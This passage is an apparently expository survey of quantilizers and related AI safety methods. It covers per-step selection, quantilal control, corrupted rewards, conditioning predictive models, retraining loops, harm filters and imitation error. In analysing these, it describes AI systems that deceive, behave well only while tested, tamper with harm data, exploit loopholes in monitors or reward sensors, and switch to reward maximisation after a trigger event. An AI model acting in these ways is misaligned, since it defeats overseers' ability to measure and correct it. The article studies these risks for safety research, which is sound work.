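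Selecting one step at a time can multiply the button's probability by at most four per step, however much easier the killing would make the later steps. So moderation at each step provably helps against acts that people would hardly ever commit in any situation. The 10⁻²⁰ probability in every state is an assumption of the toy model, and in practice designers would have to establish something like it.

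### Where the assumption breaks

Designers estimate how harmful ordinary steps are from records of states that people have been in. Pouring a beaker down the sink usually does no harm, but it may if a chemist has taken five unusual steps and produced a compound no laboratory has made before.

A few exceptions to the condition are enough to make the factors multiply across steps again. Suppose that the condition holds with a step cost of 1 except in some bad states, where an ordinary step has an expected cost of 1,000. People are in such a state before the sixth step only once in ten million runs, so these states add 0.0001 to the average human cost, too little to detect in any record. Five steps at q = 0.1 could make the bad states 100,000 times as likely, raising their probability to 1%. The sixth step could then cost 10,000 on average in those states, so they could add 100 to the designers'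 calculated bound of 60.

The condition also fails when harm comes only from a combination of steps. For example, a plant might have six safety systems, and at each of six scheduled points the operator has an independent 10% chance of switching a different one off for maintenance. Having all six off causes a disaster with a harm of one million. Human operators cause it on average once in a million runs, so their average harm is 1 per run. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, applied to each step with a score that rewards uninterrupted output, might switch off all six every time.

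This is consistent with the sum. Once five systems are off, an ordinary sixth step has a 10% chance of completing the disaster, so its expected cost is 100,000. Designers who averaged over all recorded sixth steps would have estimated that cost at 1.

Real operators would probably be more cautious than these imaginary ones. Someone who sees five safety systems off will be very reluctant to switch off the sixth. If only one operator in a million would do it in that state, the expected cost of the step is 1 under the base distribution γ and at most 10 under the quantilizer. This protection comes from the operator's caution, so γ must represent people who can see the whole situation. If designers split the work into narrow pieces and ask what a person would do with one of them in isolation, they remove the information that would have made the person stop.

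When a task is split into steps, assigning delayed harm to the wrong step can make the safety bound too low. Suppose programmers leave a test account open one time in ten, and the next reviewer fails to close it one time in ten. An account that stays open leads to harm of 100, so the human average is 1. Designers might assign this harm to the programming step and calculate a bound of 10 for q = 0.1. But if the score rewards speed, the system may leave the account open and skip closing it every time, causing harm of 100. The designers based their estimate on records in which people usually closed open accounts afterwards. They should have assigned the harm to the review step, where ordinary behavior with an open account has an expected harm of 10 and the correct bound is 100. If the harm takes decades to appear, the records may not contain it at all.

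### What the score for a step should measure

If a system ranks each step by its own prediction of the final result, it might steer through a series of ordinary-looking steps to an outcome that no person would have chosen. It could instead rank short stretches of work by how good the supervising person thinks the situation is at the end of each one.

In chess, the system would look for a few moves that lead to a position its user rates highly but would have needed luck to reach alone. It would repeat this from each new position, and over a whole game it would play much better than the user. It would probably still lose to an engine that optimizes freely for winning, but a supporter of the idea thought this might be good enough.

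The drawback of splitting the task is that it relies heavily on the user's judgment. A skeptic noted that chess programs are so much stronger than people that people misjudge many of the best moves. Suppose that in any position, 1% of the moves people would make lead to positions they wrongly like. In 40 moves, a person makes 0.4 such mistakes on average. A system with q = 0.1 could make four, because moves that fool the user score well. The number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the game, which is far better than exponential growth, but a single misjudged position may be enough to lose.

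### Why repeated decisions are hard for an ordinary quantilizer

MIRI reports, citing Taylor's paper, that quantilizers have a weakness in repeated games. Good and bad luck average out over many rounds, so even the best runs in the base distribution are not much better than typical ones.

Suppose a system plays 100 rounds, and people succeed in 10% of them. If the system treats all 100 rounds as one action and uses q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1% of human runs, which average about 19 successes. Its expected hidden cost is at most 100 times that of a human run. To succeed in every round, it would need q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

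If the system instead chooses separately in each round with q = 0.1, it succeeds in all 100. When costs add across rounds and human play has the same expected cost in each round, the system's expected cost is at most ten times the hidden cost of a human run. Taylor explored this case, a sequence of independent games with additive utilities and costs. Without that independence, the system's early choices could lead to harm in later rounds, and the bound rises to 10¹⁰⁰ times the hidden cost of a human run.

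Even if the rounds are independent, the bound grows with their number. If ordinary behavior causes a catastrophe one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one with probability at most one in ten million per decision. A widely used system could quickly make ten million decisions, at which point the bound on the chance of at least one catastrophe is vacuous or nearly so.

### Quantilal control

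Many tasks are a series of connected decisions, in which each action changes the situation for the next. The standard model for such tasks is a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states and a set of actions. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. Each state has a reward, and later rewards usually count for less.

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizing to such processes in two April 2018 posts, calling the result *quantilal control*. Its cost-independence assumption is that the hidden cost is an unknown penalty attached to each state, which adds up over time in the same way as the reward. The harm of being in a state therefore doesn't depend on how the system got there. The designers know only that the average penalty under a reference policy, such as human behavior, is at most k.

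As in Taylor's contest, an adversary then distributes the penalty to do the most damage. It puts all of the penalty on the state in which the system spends the most extra time relative to people. The best policy therefore maximizes

average reward − k × (largest factor by which it increases the share of time spent in any state).

For a single choice, this is the quantilizer's guaranteed value, E[U] − k/q. For a longer task, the ratio compares time spent in states rather than whole histories. A 100-step sequence that no person would ever produce adds no extra penalty if people regularly visit each state along the way.

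This works well in the repeated game. If each success earns a reward of 1 and k is 0.02 per round, a quantilal policy guarantees a total of 100 − 100 × 0.02 × 10 = 80 over 100 rounds, because it succeeds in every round and spends ten times as much time in the success state as people do. Imitation guarantees 8, and an ordinary quantilizer that chooses among whole runs guarantees less than 9 at any q.

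Splitting a hard task into ordinary steps doesn't remove the difficulty of rare solutions. An open safe is a state, and people who guess all six digits almost never reach it. A policy that always opens the safe makes that state a million times as likely, and the adversary can put the whole penalty there. The additive bound of 60 avoided this only because it assumed that ordinary behavior is nearly harmless from every reachable state, including those that people almost never see. Quantilal control drops that assumption and requires designers to know only the average penalty under human behavior, but its guarantee weakens in proportion to how rare the desired states are.

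Designers could try to hide how rare the solution is by leaving the history out of the state. If the state records only whether the current digit is correct, for example, the ratio falls to ten. But the state must include anything that affects harm, which in the plant with six safety systems includes how many are already off.

Kosoy proved that a best quantilal policy needs only the current state and the time to choose an action. If later rewards shrink by a constant factor per step, it needs only the state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it generally has to randomize its choices. She also gave a linear programming algorithm that finds such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the process's description, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. But the algorithm requires every state and transition probability in advance, and nobody can list those for a research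 laboratory.

### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models the problem without any reference to human behavior. It studies an agent that sees a reward between 0 and 1 in each state, but in some states the observed reward is wrong. For example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper first proves that if any pattern of errors is possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy, so a better guarantee requires some assumption about the errors.

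Their quantilizing agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, goes there and stays. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- At most a fraction f of the states have a wrong reward.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never falls into a trap.
- It can remain in any state it likes.
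- High rewards are common. At least half of the states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on for every level.

With a threshold h, at least a fraction 1 − h of the states qualify. At most a fraction f/(1 − h) of these are corrupt, and the others are worth at least h. The average true reward is therefore at least h × (1 − f/(1 − h)). This bound is highest at h = 1 − √f. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97, and the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an ideal agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reward maximizer can lose almost all of the reward.

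The last assumption excludes tasks that need a tiny q. Suppose only one state in a million is good, and the 0.1% of states that are corrupt all show full reward. The agent then picks a good state about one time in a thousand. The no-trap assumption matters as much for safety, because an agent that visits every state once will also visit any state where it could do irreversible damage.

Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that learns to maximize observed reward. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The last column shows the average true reward from choosing among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile with equal probability.

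| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | Fair choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantilizer did better when there were more good tiles, as the theory predicts. The theorem's recommended threshold for a grid with one corrupt tile in 25 is 0.8, but with a single goal tile, a quantilizer using that threshold did hardly better than Q-learning. A grid with one goal tile doesn't meet the assumption that high rewards are common. Results also varied widely between runs, since an agent that settles on the wrong tile stays there.

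Few real tasks let an agent earn its reward by staying in one state, so Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that choose among whole policies. Sampling at random from the high-scoring policies gives no protection if a single corrupt state is easy to reach by many routes, because most of those policies will then collect the same false reward. Everitt and colleagues propose sorting policies into non-overlapping groups by the states that supply their reward, and favoring policies that draw on many states, since a policy that collects its reward from 50 states is unlikely to have found only corrupt ones.

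The proven bound for this version doesn't assume that rewards are common or that the agent can stay where it likes, but it is often weak. If the agent spends nine steps in ten traveling between rewarding states, the guaranteed upper limit on loss is no lower than 0.9 out of 1. The paper describes the procedure as unsuitable for practical use because it must first estimate the value of every possible policy.

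## Can a more capable base distribution escape the tradeoff?

Designers who want a larger q can base the quantilizer on people who are better at the task. If the general public would solve a problem one time in a million and leading specialists one time in a hundred, a quantilizer based on the specialists can use q = 0.01. Whether that makes the system safer depends on how often the specialists cause catastrophes.

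When the score ranks solutions first, a quantilizer with q = p always succeeds, and its bound on the probability of catastrophe is ε/p. A more capable base distribution raises the solution rate p, but it may also raise the catastrophe rate ε. It improves the bound only if p rises by a larger factor than ε. The figures in the table are invented.

| Base distribution | Solution rate (p) | Catastrophe rate (ε) | Bound (ε/p) |
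|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ |
| Specialists who are also more careful | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Specialists whose skill raises both rates equally | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ |
| Specialists with access to dangerous equipment | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |

Every group of specialists allows a q 100 times larger than the public does, but only the careful groups give a better bound. The same test applies to average hidden cost, with k in place of ε.

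### Experts, teams and longer thinking

Experts know which steps are hazardous and take more care over them, which lowers ε. They can also do things an amateur can't, such as culture a dangerous virus, which raises ε. Which effect is larger will vary by field.

Experts' care might also show designers where the harm lies. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) explores this in a small grid world, where an agent chooses both a direction and how carefully to move. More care makes the agent more likely to move the way it intended, but it also carries a larger penalty. A learning system infers a reward that would explain the agent's moves. If an expert accepts the penalty for extra care in one place but not in another, this is evidence that a slip in the first place would be catastrophic and a slip in the second merely undesirable. The simplest version of the method assumes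 that people follow the best policy exactly, but those who played the game did not. Experts also take care only over hazards they know about, and a new solution to a hard problem may bring unknown ones.

Teams lower ε/p if their members check each other. Suppose a colleague reviews every plan and stops nine in ten of the catastrophic ones, along with one in ten of the solutions. Then ε falls tenfold while p falls by a tenth, so the bound becomes nine times tighter. But a team can also cause catastrophes that no individual could. If a catastrophe takes twenty skilled people, its probability is practically zero when the base distribution is one person's behavior, but it may not be when the distribution is a large laboratory's.

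Longer deliberation looks more promising. If each day of work has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, a simulated person who works for 1,000 years succeeds about 31% of the time. If each day's work also carries its own risk of catastrophe, that risk grows almost as much and ε/p hardly changes. But if the simulated person only thinks, and the designers act only on the final plan, any harm comes from that one plan, so ε could stay near 10⁻⁹ while p rises to 0.31. The simulated person also rejects ideas that would hurt people, including ones that an incomplete score would not rule out.

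Nobody has ever watched a person think for 1,000 years, so designers would have to guess at ε. Carey also thinks that brain emulation and factored cognition can basically deliver only faster thinking, not better thinking. Brain emulation runs a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer, and factored cognition splits a question into many small ones for separate people or copies to answer. Both raise p on tasks where more time would help, but p stays at zero on a task that no person could solve in any amount of time.

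Another suggestion is to make each action less probable the larger its measured impact on the world, which requires no model of human behavior. This lowers ε, since catastrophes have a large impact, but it also lowers p for a task like curing cancer, since a cure would have a large impact too. If the weighting cuts both rates by the same factor, the bound doesn't change.

### Conditioning on capable people

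Designers who have a general model of human behavior may be able to prompt it to imitate an expert instead of building a new model from expert data. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers a prompt that describes the author as extremely capable as well as good. He expects the model to respond with the best human performance, but he also expects bad outcomes to become more likely. His example is a biologist who invents an extremely beneficial technology that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn notes that this problem arises whenever people gain capabilities, not only with AI.

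Jermyn thinks the danger grows as q shrinks, because the system may start to imitate biologists more capable than anyone alive, a living biologist having the best insight of their life, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a good human biologist. He also thinks the actions of very capable agents are riskier as a class, so ε rises along with 1/q. His conclusion depends on how fast ε rises, which he doesn't estimate. A capable group whose ε rises more slowly than its p would still give a better bound.

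Without new evidence about the capable group, though, conditioning gains nothing. Let E be the condition, such as "the author is among the most capable thousandth of people", and let e be its probability under γ. Conditioning discards everything outside E and divides the probability of everything inside it by e. A quantilizer that then keeps the top fraction q′ of this narrower distribution divides by q′ as well, so its probability ratio relative to γ can be as high as 1/(e·q′). To succeed reliably, q′ must be no larger than the solution rate inside E, which is γ(solutions in E)/e. The e cancels:

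1/(e·q′) ≥ 1/γ(solutions in E) ≥ 1/p.

With p = 10⁻⁶ and every solution coming from the most capable thousandth, the solution rate inside E is 10⁻³. The designers can then use q′ = 10⁻³, which multiplies probabilities by up to 1,000, but conditioning on E has already multiplied them by 1,000, so the combined factor is still a million. If half of the solutions come from people outside E, the combined factor is two million, which is worse than quantilizing the original distribution. Conditioning is itself a form of selection, but it happens in the prompt, so the designers can't see it in q′.

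Separate evidence about E changes this. If the most capable thousandth cause catastrophes no more often than everyone else, at 10⁻⁹ per attempt, the bound is 10⁻⁹/10⁻³, or one in a million. If they cause all of the catastrophes, their rate is 10⁻⁶ and the bound is one in a thousand, the same as without conditioning.

Conditioning on the quality of the result, rather than on the author, can give a worse base distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, which in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional people but by 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. A model that predicts what would appear in the world may therefore respond to a request for superhuman work by predicting the output of an AI system, and nobody has shown that such output is safe to sample from.

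This limits how improbable a result designers can safely request. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 10⁻⁷ to the existence of a hidden, hostile AI that could produce the result the designers condition on. If people would produce that result with probability 10⁻⁶, there is about a 9% chance that the predicted author is the hostile AI. At 10⁻⁹, the chance is 99%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests conditioning on events that would make advanced AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories. That can't reduce the probability of a hostile AI below what the model assigns to one already existing.

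### The cost of evidence about a rare harm

Most evidence that a group is safe is a record of attempts without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the catastrophe rate is below 10⁻⁶ takes about three million independent clean attempts. The table gives the evidence needed to keep a reliable quantilizer's risk below one in a thousand on a one-in-a-million task, assuming every solution comes from the group.

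| Group whose behavior the designers sample | Solution rate | Catastrophe rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
| The most capable thousandth | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| People who solve the task | 1 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |

Three billion attempts by everyone would include about three million by the most capable 0.1% of people and about 3,000 solutions. The rows therefore require the same events and differ only in how finely those events are sorted. Narrowing the base distribution saves the designers from checking irrelevant records, but it can't create missing ones, such as past solutions to an unsolved problem.

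A clean record is also no evidence against harm that someone has successfully hidden. Similarly, Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that tests of AI systems are spot checks, which can reveal bad behavior but can't show that there is none, because conditions in use may differ from those in the test. A system might also recognize that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, in which case even three million clean trials would be very weak evidence of safety.

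### Retraining on selected outputs

Designers could improve the base distribution repeatedly instead of finding more capable people. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes how this might work. A model learns from records of human attempts and their scores, then produces new attempts, aiming for a score at, say, the 95th percentile of those seen so far. The designers add these attempts to the training data, and as typical scores rise, so does the 95th percentile.

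A commenter on Jermyn's post proposed improving a quantilizer gradually. The designers would always ask for the work of a pretty good biologist, rather than that of the world's best biologist on their best day, and let the model's idea of "pretty good" drift upwards. Jermyn replied that the tradeoff between power and safety is built into any guarantee a quantilizer offers. He thought gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI and was at least better than asking for superhuman work directly. But he found it plausible that a continuous path leads from the median human to a very dangerous model.

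The arithmetic supports his first point. After one round at q = 0.1, no action is more than ten times as likely as it was under γ. The second round starts from this new distribution and can multiply probabilities by ten again. If the model copies the selected attempts exactly and the score stays the same, six rounds give the same distribution as a single quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶, and so the same bound of a million times k. Selecting attempts above the 95th percentile raises the factor to 20 per round, so five rounds exceed a million. A learned model would also copy imperfectly, adding errors in each round.

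The factor comes from selecting samples, not from training the model on them. Tomek Korbak, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a comment on the proposal. Access to the reward drives novelty and improvement, and a model trained on its own unselected samples should stay the same on average.

Working in rounds lets people watch how the system's behavior changes. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* argues that a new kind of bad behavior would become common slowly, giving people time to give it low scores before it came to look normal. Suppose a harmful behavior has a base probability of 10⁻⁹ and scores higher than the genuine solutions, and people read 1,000 outputs in each round. With q = 0.1, the behavior makes up one output in 10,000 in the fifth round, so readers have about a 10% chance of seeing it. Their chance rises to 63% in the sixth round, and in the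 seventh they almost certainly see it. If nobody acts, the behavior makes up every output in the ninth round. The warning comes in time to prevent that, though with p = 10⁻⁶ it comes only as the system becomes able to solve the task. It also depends on readers recognizing the behavior, which they may not do if the behavior is deception. The post acknowledges that a system left online for long enough could come to treat deception as normal.

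The post also suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, perhaps 50%, from the original human attempts. The solutions' share of the data then grows about fivefold per round instead of tenfold, so a quantilizer first solves the task reliably in the ninth round instead of the sixth. This gives the designers three more rounds to notice a problem, but the quantilizer still ends up making the solutions a million times as likely as they were under γ, as every reliable solver must.

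Selecting recorded attempts by their results adds another risk. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* studies a similar search method, which repeatedly refocuses a distribution on the highest-scoring percentage of a sample, and shows that it doesn't maximize the average score when scores are noisy. Suppose half of all attempts follow a plan that always scores 20, and half follow a gamble that scores 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worse on average, but the top 5% of attempts are all successful gambles, so a model that learns from them will gamble every time. If failed gambles also do damage, the selected records contain no sign of it, and the model learns the more harmful plan even though the per-round limit of 1/q still holds.

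*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) selects recorded actions by their estimated value, which removes the luck to the extent that the estimates are good. It calls its method safe in the sense that it only encourages actions already in the data, which is useful when designers know that the people or system that produced the data behave safely. This condition on the base distribution would no longer be met automatically if the method were applied repeatedly to the model's own output.

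*Conditioning Predictive Models* warns against a similar loop, in which designers ask a model to predict a year of research, give it the result as a starting point, and ask for another year. A year of research that appears overnight is less likely than one that takes a year, so each pass makes the situation more improbable, until a hidden AI becomes the best explanation. The paper instead proposes running many separate requests in parallel, each for something people might plausibly do. This works only if the research divides into independent pieces. If each run independently has the same small chance *p* of imitating a deceptive AI, designers should expect to encounter one after about 1/*p* runs.

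### Measuring safety between rounds

The factors of 1/q stop multiplying if designers measure the catastrophe rate again after each round. Suppose they have shown that the current model's rate is below 10⁻⁶. Another round at q = 0.1 gives a model whose rate is at most 10⁻⁵. If they then show that the new model's rate is also below 10⁻⁶, the bound after the next round is again 10⁻⁵, and it stays there as long as they do this after every round. Without new measurements, the bound would rise from 10⁻⁶ to a vacuous 1 after six rounds.

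Each measurement takes about three million trials without a catastrophe. Before the test, the designers know only that the new model causes a catastrophe at most once in 100,000 attempts, so three million real attempts could cause 30. They would therefore have to test the model where a catastrophe can't do any damage, perhaps in a simulation or by having people review plans that nobody carries out. The guarantee then depends on the simulation or the reviewers detecting every kind of harm that matters.

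In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of measurement into a working method for more common harms. They start with a policy known to be safe and a record of the times it broke some constraint, and they want to use an untested policy that performs better. Because they know how likely each policy is to take each recorded action, they can reweight the record to estimate how often the new policy would break the constraint. They then cap the probability ratio between the two policies, starting with a cautious value and raising it for as long as the estimated risk, with a margin for error, stays within what the user will tolerate. The order of the search matters because picking the boldest policy that looks safe would favor policies whose risk happened to be underestimated.

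The cap plays the role of 1/q in a quantilizer, whose designers have to assume that all the harm lies where the system will look. This method instead uses the record to estimate where the harm lies. The guarantee holds for finite samples and extends to several rounds of improvement. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on answering medical questions without making false claims and on designing biological molecules that can be made. Moderate risk control even improved the results on the molecule task, because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't work.

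Those harms are frequent and easy to observe, unlike catastrophes, for which the size of the record limits the cap. If a safe policy has taken 10,000 actions without a violation, its violation rate is below about three in 10,000. A cap of 33 then keeps the new policy's rate below about 1%. A cap of a million with a tolerated risk of one in a thousand would require about three billion actions without a violation, the same number as in the first row of the table above.

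### Filtering out harmful actions

Designers can also lower ε directly, by removing harmful actions from the base distribution before the quantilizer selects anything. Let m be the share of catastrophes that the filter misses, and f the share of solutions that it wrongly rejects. The bound becomes

(ε/p) × m/(1 − f).

A filter that misses one catastrophe in a thousand and rejects no solutions allows q to be a thousand times smaller for the same bound. If ε and p are both 10⁻⁹, the original bound is vacuous and the new bound is 1 in 1,000. Solutions to very hard problems are unusual, so the filter loses most of its benefit if it rejects anything unusual. If it rejects 99% of solutions, the bound improves only tenfold.

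If the missed catastrophes are the ones that also solve the task, the filter still improves the bound but not the actual risk. Suppose that one catastrophe in a thousand would also solve the task, and that the filter misses exactly these. It removes the other 999, but a quantilizer with q = p would never have chosen them, because they aren't solutions. With ε and p both at 10⁻⁹, the actual risk is one in a thousand with or without the filter.

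The designers also have to measure m on examples of catastrophes, and most of their examples will probably be accidents. Suppose that 1% of the catastrophes people might cause are deliberate drastic steps, and that the filter misses half of these and one in a thousand of the rest. Its true miss rate is about 0.6%, six times the 0.1% that a test on accidents would show.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a filter that judges each action when an AI system proposes it. They compare it to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories about the world differ but all fit the evidence. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, so the filter uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory that is still plausible, and rejects the action if that probability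 is too high.

A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every likelier theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ the designers choose, the true theory always remains plausible. As long as it does, the filter's estimate of an action's probability of harm is never too low.

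A limit on each action's chance of causing harm would be much better for a quantilizer than a limit on the average. If every action the filter approves has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, then so does any selection among those actions, and the bound doesn't grow by a factor of 1/q, however rare the solutions are. But this requires a great deal of information about harm. The prior must give some probability to the true theory, and the system needs a source of data about which outcomes are harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave that source to future work.

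The filter was tested on a simulated gambling machine with ten options whose average payoffs the agent had to learn. The machine exploded, ending the game, if a single payoff exceeded a threshold, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games for each setting, a filter with α close to 0 rejected almost everything, and one with α close to 1 rejected little and often allowed explosions. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simple average over the theories. When α was large, the filter usually underestimated the danger of options whose true chance of exploding was one half.

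With 1,024 equally likely theories at the start, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is small enough to make the filter overcautious. Even a filter given the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per action, since 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

An AI system could also tamper with the data about harm, and the evidence would then begin to favor the theory that harm is whatever gets recorded as harm. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α would probably keep the correct theory among the plausible ones up to the first act of tampering, so the filter could reject that act as itself harmful.

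In practice, a neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, and one open problem they list is how to stop the agent from learning to find loopholes in the estimator. A quantilizer is less exposed to such loopholes than a maximizer because it can make a wrongly approved action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The factor of 1/q therefore applies again, but to the estimator's mistakes instead of every catastrophe people might cause.

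### When the solution is already common

Suppose one of these proposals works so well that half of all attempts under the new base distribution solve the task. The quantilizer then needs only q = 0.5 and at most doubles the expected hidden cost. It also adds very little, since anyone could get a solution by sampling a few times and checking the results. Almost all of the ability to solve the task, and almost all of the risk, now comes from the base distribution. The quantilizer theorem bounds the expected hidden cost only relative to that distribution's average, so the designers need a separate argument that this average is low.

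*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the same difficulty for models that predict the future. Asking a model to predict future research is probably safe if dangerous AI systems are unlikely to exist in the future, but very unsafe if they are likely to exist. The method by itself would therefore help only in a world that was already going to be safe. The most modest remedy the paper considers is to ask for less, and to treat any request for more than people would be likely to produce as unsafe.

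If an established research institute has completed 30,000 projects without a catastrophe, its catastrophe rate is below about one in 10,000. A quantilizer based on its staff's behavior then has a bound of one in 5,000 on a task the staff would solve half the time. The bound is 1% on a task they would solve one time in a hundred, and vacuous on a task they would solve one time in a million. Making that last task easy would require a base distribution far more capable than the institute, and the institute's safety record would be no evidence about how that distribution behaves.

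## Can a language model stand in for human behavior when q is tiny?

Nobody can sample from the true distribution of human behavior, so designers would have to sample from a model trained to imitate people, most likely a language model. The quantilizer theorem would then limit harm relative to that model. A small difference between the model and the people hardly matters at q = 0.1, but at q = 10⁻⁶ it can determine nearly everything the system does.

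### How imitation error enters the bound

The *imitation error*, δ, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the learned model and the real base distribution give to the same event. If people cause a catastrophe with probability ε, the model may cause one with probability up to ε + δ. A quantilizer that samples from the model can raise this by a factor of 1/q, so

probability of catastrophe ≤ (ε + δ)/q.

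The table compares this with perfect imitation when ε = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 10⁻³.

| q | Bound with perfect imitation (ε/q) | Bound with δ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 10% |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 (vacuous) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 (vacuous) |

Imitating safer people would not help, because the last column would look the same even if ε were zero. To keep the risk below 1%, q has to be at least 100 times δ. At q = 10⁻⁶, the one-in-a-thousand bound would hold again only if ε + δ were at most 10⁻⁹.

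In the worst case, a model copies people perfectly 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise proposes a disaster that scores well, so δ = 10⁻³. These disasters then fill the whole top millionth of its proposals ranked by score, and a quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ picks one every time. If only one human attempt in a million succeeds, a model with the same δ might also never produce a success. The bound on average hidden cost is even more fragile, because a model that gives a little extra probability to an extremely costly action can have an average cost far above k.

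Testing is an impractical way to show that δ is small enough. An error of 10⁻⁹ might consist of one kind of output that the model produces once in a billion samples and people never produce, so testers would have to read about a billion samples to expect to see it. Designers could instead bound δ by adding up the model's average error at each token (the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step), because the error for a whole text is at most the sum of these averages. For a plan of 1,000 tokens, an average error of one in a million per token guarantees only δ ≤ 10⁻³. Guaranteeing δ ≤ 10⁻⁹ would require an average error of one in a trillion per token.

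The model's errors would do much less damage if the designers could limit how many times more likely it makes any event than people do. With a limit of two, the bound would be 2ε/q, or two in a thousand at q = 10⁻⁶. Ordinary training doesn't enforce such a limit. A language model learns by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what people wrote. A model that gives zero probability to something people do write has infinite loss, while one that reserves 0.1% of its probability for texts nobody would write loses only about 0.001 nats per text. Training therefore tends to leave a little probability on inhuman behavior, which a quantilizer can multiply by up to 1/q.

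### Why staying close to an imitator can mean leaving people behind

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem for reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence. Such a limit is weaker than a quantilizer's cap even when the divergence is measured from real human behavior. The paper shows that the limit can fail completely when the divergence is measured from an imitator.

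Suppose an imitator gives a probability of 0.1% to an action people never take, but otherwise matches them. It is a good imitator, since the KL divergence of people from it is only 0.001 nats. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes does what they never do. Safety depends on the system's divergence from people, whereas training only makes the divergence of people from the imitator small.

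The main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that might describe how the demonstrators behave. It gives a program of length L an initial weight of 2⁻ᴸ and updates the weights as it sees more data. For each program, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, and from then on maximizes the reward. If this second program is Δ bits longer, it starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. That ratio stays the same however much data the imitator sees before the event, because the two programs make the same predictions until then. Once the event occurs, the imitator gives at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its predictions to maximizing reward. A system that maximizes reward from that point on therefore has a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator, however well the demonstrators behaved.

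The extra length Δ covers descriptions of the reward and the event, a reward target, and a fixed amount of planning code. The reward may be very simple, such as a running total. Simple unprecedented events, such as the arrival of a new date, also keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that as time passes, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so more training data barely raises the safe KL limit. While it waits for such an event, the system can imitate people, which uses none of its KL budget.

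The proof bounds a ratio of probabilities, so it applies to quantilizers too. A reward maximizer is at most 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator to take any sequence of actions, which fits within a quantilizer's cap of 1/q once q is 2^(−Δ) or smaller. At q = 10⁻⁶ the cap allows only about 20 bits, probably far too few to describe a planner, so the theorem gives little reason to worry about one decision at that setting. Fifty decisions in a row, each with q = 10⁻⁶, allow about 1,000 bits. The theorem also changes how honest solutions compare with drastic steps, because an imitator that can't rule out a drastic step gives it some probability even if people never take it, and that probability stays the same as honest solutions become rarer.

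Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real system runs this idealized procedure. They treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and argue that a problem with it should make people wary of systems that get closer to it.

### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. They started with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model, which also played the student. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and the network's design limited the teacher's total departure from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per episode.

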